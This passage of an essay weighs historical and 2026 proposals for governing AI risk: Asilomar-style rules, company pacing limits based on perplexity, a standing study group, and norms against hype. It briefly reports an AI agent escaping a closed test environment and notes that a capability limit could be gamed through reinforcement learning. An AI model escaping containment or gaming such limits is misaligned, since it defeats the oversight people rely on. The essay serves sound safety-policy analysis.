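The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into rules in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the experiments proved less dangerous than people had feared. No known epidemic came of the work, but the precautions may not be the reason, since the danger may have been small all along. Still, the biologists acted on a risk they could not prove, and their field suffered no lasting harm. Critics complain that the meeting set aside biological weapons and most ethical questions.

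Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI's 2009 panel, admired the result and hoped to produce a report as crisp and readable as the biologists'. But they had no similar set of rules to put in it, because nobody had sorted AI experiments by risk.

In 1985, AI researchers could have adopted two rules, for example. The first would have required a program's builders to test how it handled ambiguous orders before it could issue commands on a network outside the laboratory. That rule would have applied by the early 1990s, when Oren Etzioni was building such programs. The second would have required anyone whose program could improve its own design without help to tell the AAAI before leaving it to run unattended. Both rules would have been crude, and the second would have had no use for decades, but they would have placed almost no burden on researchers.

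Enforcement might have been easier than it is today. The NIH could withhold grants from biologists who broke its rules, though it could not bind private companies. DARPA had similar power over America's leading AI laboratories in 1985. But DARPA wanted self-driving military vehicles and may not have welcomed rules that slowed their development.

### The pacing proposals of 2026

AI companies are now drafting conditional plans themselves. Pachocki wants companies to adopt "common limits" on their models (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Each company would promise not to cross a limit, based partly on perplexity, until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour to a set standard. Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity figures as a first step, conceding that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (quoted in Mowshowitz,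 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would let the limits rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Their proposal is still only an outline. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not.

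Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's figures, but he has doubts about perplexity as a limit. A model first learns to predict text, which is when companies measure its perplexity, and then learns by reinforcement to do things like write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game, and that a company close to the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. The model could then become dangerous without crossing the limit.

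Anthropic wants laws as well as promises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei proposes legislation that combines risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

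Conditional plans are hard to keep because people write them when the trigger is remote and they have little to lose, but must follow them when they have a lot to lose. Anthropic's recent delay in training its next model shows how easily a company can change its own rules. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had yet reached. In this case Anthropic made its standard stricter, to its own disadvantage. But a company that can raise a standard just before a training run can also lower one, and Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

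OpenAI also acted against its commercial interest in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. So companies sometimes do this, but they would be easier to rely on if outsiders could see when a trigger had been met. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help with that. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three figures that could also help: the share of AI research that AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

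A plan can also have a good trigger but an inadequate response. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would need an international agreement. His group estimates that Anthropic's delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry so that others will copy its safety practices. He argues that racing to the front gives rivals a reason to race too.

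Researchers in 1985 would have had more time and fewer competitors, but less idea of which capabilities to name in their plans. As machines changed, there would probably have been good reasons to rewrite those plans. The rewriting would have had to be done by someone who did not stand to gain from a weaker plan.

### A small standing group

Eric Horvitz wanted the questions his 2009 panel had raised to outlast it. Early in 2014 he took a proposal to Stanford because he thought a university would be the most stable host, and Stanford accepted it that June (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Every five years, a standing committee with rotating members recruits a new panel, which works for about a year and publishes a report. The committee can also order special studies between panels, and it keeps a public archive.

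This design has worked in one important respect. The study has kept going, and anyone can compare its panels. The 2016 panel dismissed superhuman robots, while the 2026 panel reported that general-purpose AI had become an everyday reality. Horvitz also suggested that the study examine how accurate past predictions of AI's progress had been, which the field had rarely done.

However, the study falls somewhat short of the institution that the field lacked in 1985. Its panels cover the whole of AI and society, and its founding document lists loss of control as one of 18 topics, which range from privacy to neuroscience. Horvitz asks how loss of control could happen and what research would make it less likely. But he also expects the harm from delays in using AI to keep outweighing the concerns people have raised, and worries that anxiety about losing control could slow or stop valuable research.

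These are reasonable opinions, but they show how a field can capture a group that is supposed to warn it, even if nobody acts in bad faith. The field's leaders choose members they respect, who mostly share their assumptions, and the group then repeats those assumptions with more authority in its reports. The 2016 panel's unsupported dismissal may be an example. A more independent group risks having no influence. In 1940, for example, American officials dissolved the advisory group that included Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard.

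A better design for 1985 would have been to pay a handful of researchers to spend most of their time on unlikely but serious outcomes. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, including overheads, four researchers would have cost $4 million over ten years, or about 0.4% of the roughly $1 billion that DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative spent in its decade. They would have needed a long-term grant from someone other than the sponsors of the projects they studied. They should also have published their individual probability estimates, so that nobody could obscure a dissent as the 2009 panel's summary obscured David McAllester's.

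Such a group could have started on problems that did not require advanced machines, such as the off-switch game. It could also have run the polls and kept the conditional plans up to date. It might still have wasted much of its technical work on expert systems.

### Opposing hype without opposing the subject

The field would still have needed a norm against exaggeration, since one person's false promise can damage everyone's reputation. Exaggeration takes effort to detect, though. A reviewer has to read a paper carefully to judge whether its claims go beyond its evidence, but can recognise a disreputable subject from the title. Busy people are therefore likely to start avoiding the whole subject, even if they originally objected only to the exaggerated claims about it.

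Researchers can discuss human-level machines without predicting when they will arrive. In their article on research priorities, Russell and colleagues discuss machines that outperform people at most intellectual tasks, but give no date for them. They argue only that the chance of such machines is not negligible, and that this justifies a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting the research. Signing a letter takes little effort, and some may have signed it for its recommendations on jobs or self-driving cars, but the response suggests that many people would accept a sober discussion of the subject. Nick Bostrom's talk in Phoenix still met a hostile reaction a year later, so one sober document was not enough to change the general attitude.

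If researchers had demanded evidence for denials too, they could more easily have opposed hype without opposing work on human-level machines. Russell and colleagues recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. In 1956 Richard Woolley, Britain's Astronomer Royal, called interplanetary travel "utter bilge". Neither man suffered much for it. If a confident "never" had hurt a researcher's reputation as much as a confident "within twenty years", researchers who wanted to look sober would have had to give a range.

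The field should also have polled its members on human-level AI every two years. That would have made the subject routine, and members could have answered without declaring themselves believers.

### Ranking the alternatives

The best norm depends on how much weight we give each aim. The table scores each norm from 0 to 4 on four tests. The last two columns show total scores, one counting credibility four times and the other counting preparation four times. The scores are rough judgements, so small differences mean little.

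| Norm | Credibility | Forecasts | Preparation | Workable in 1985 | Total, credibility ×4 | Total, preparation ×4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored polls | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 21 | 15 |
| Fixed wording | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| Standing group | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 17 | 23 |
| Modesty norm | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Conditional plans | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 17 |
| Open pursuit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

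Scored polls are the best choice for someone who cares most about credibility. The modesty norm ranks fourth on that test, ahead of conditional plans and open pursuit, so its defenders had some reason to prefer it to a return to the 1960s. If preparation matters most, the standing group is best, conditional plans are second, and the modesty norm is last of the six. When all four tests count equally, polls come first with 12 points and the group second with 11. The group overtakes the polls if preparation is given more than about one and a third times the weight of each other test.

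The group's lead on preparation depends on the assumption that early safety research would have been fairly useful. If most of that research could not have been done before large neural networks existed, the group might deserve a 2 for preparation instead of a 4. Its total in the last column would then fall from 23 to 15, level with the polls and behind conditional plans.

The field could have combined these approaches. Fixed wording is of little use without a poll to supply the numbers, and a conditional plan needs someone to maintain it. Four researchers with a long-term grant could have polled the AAAI's members every two years, published the scores, and revised a short list of triggers whenever the scores showed that members had underestimated progress.
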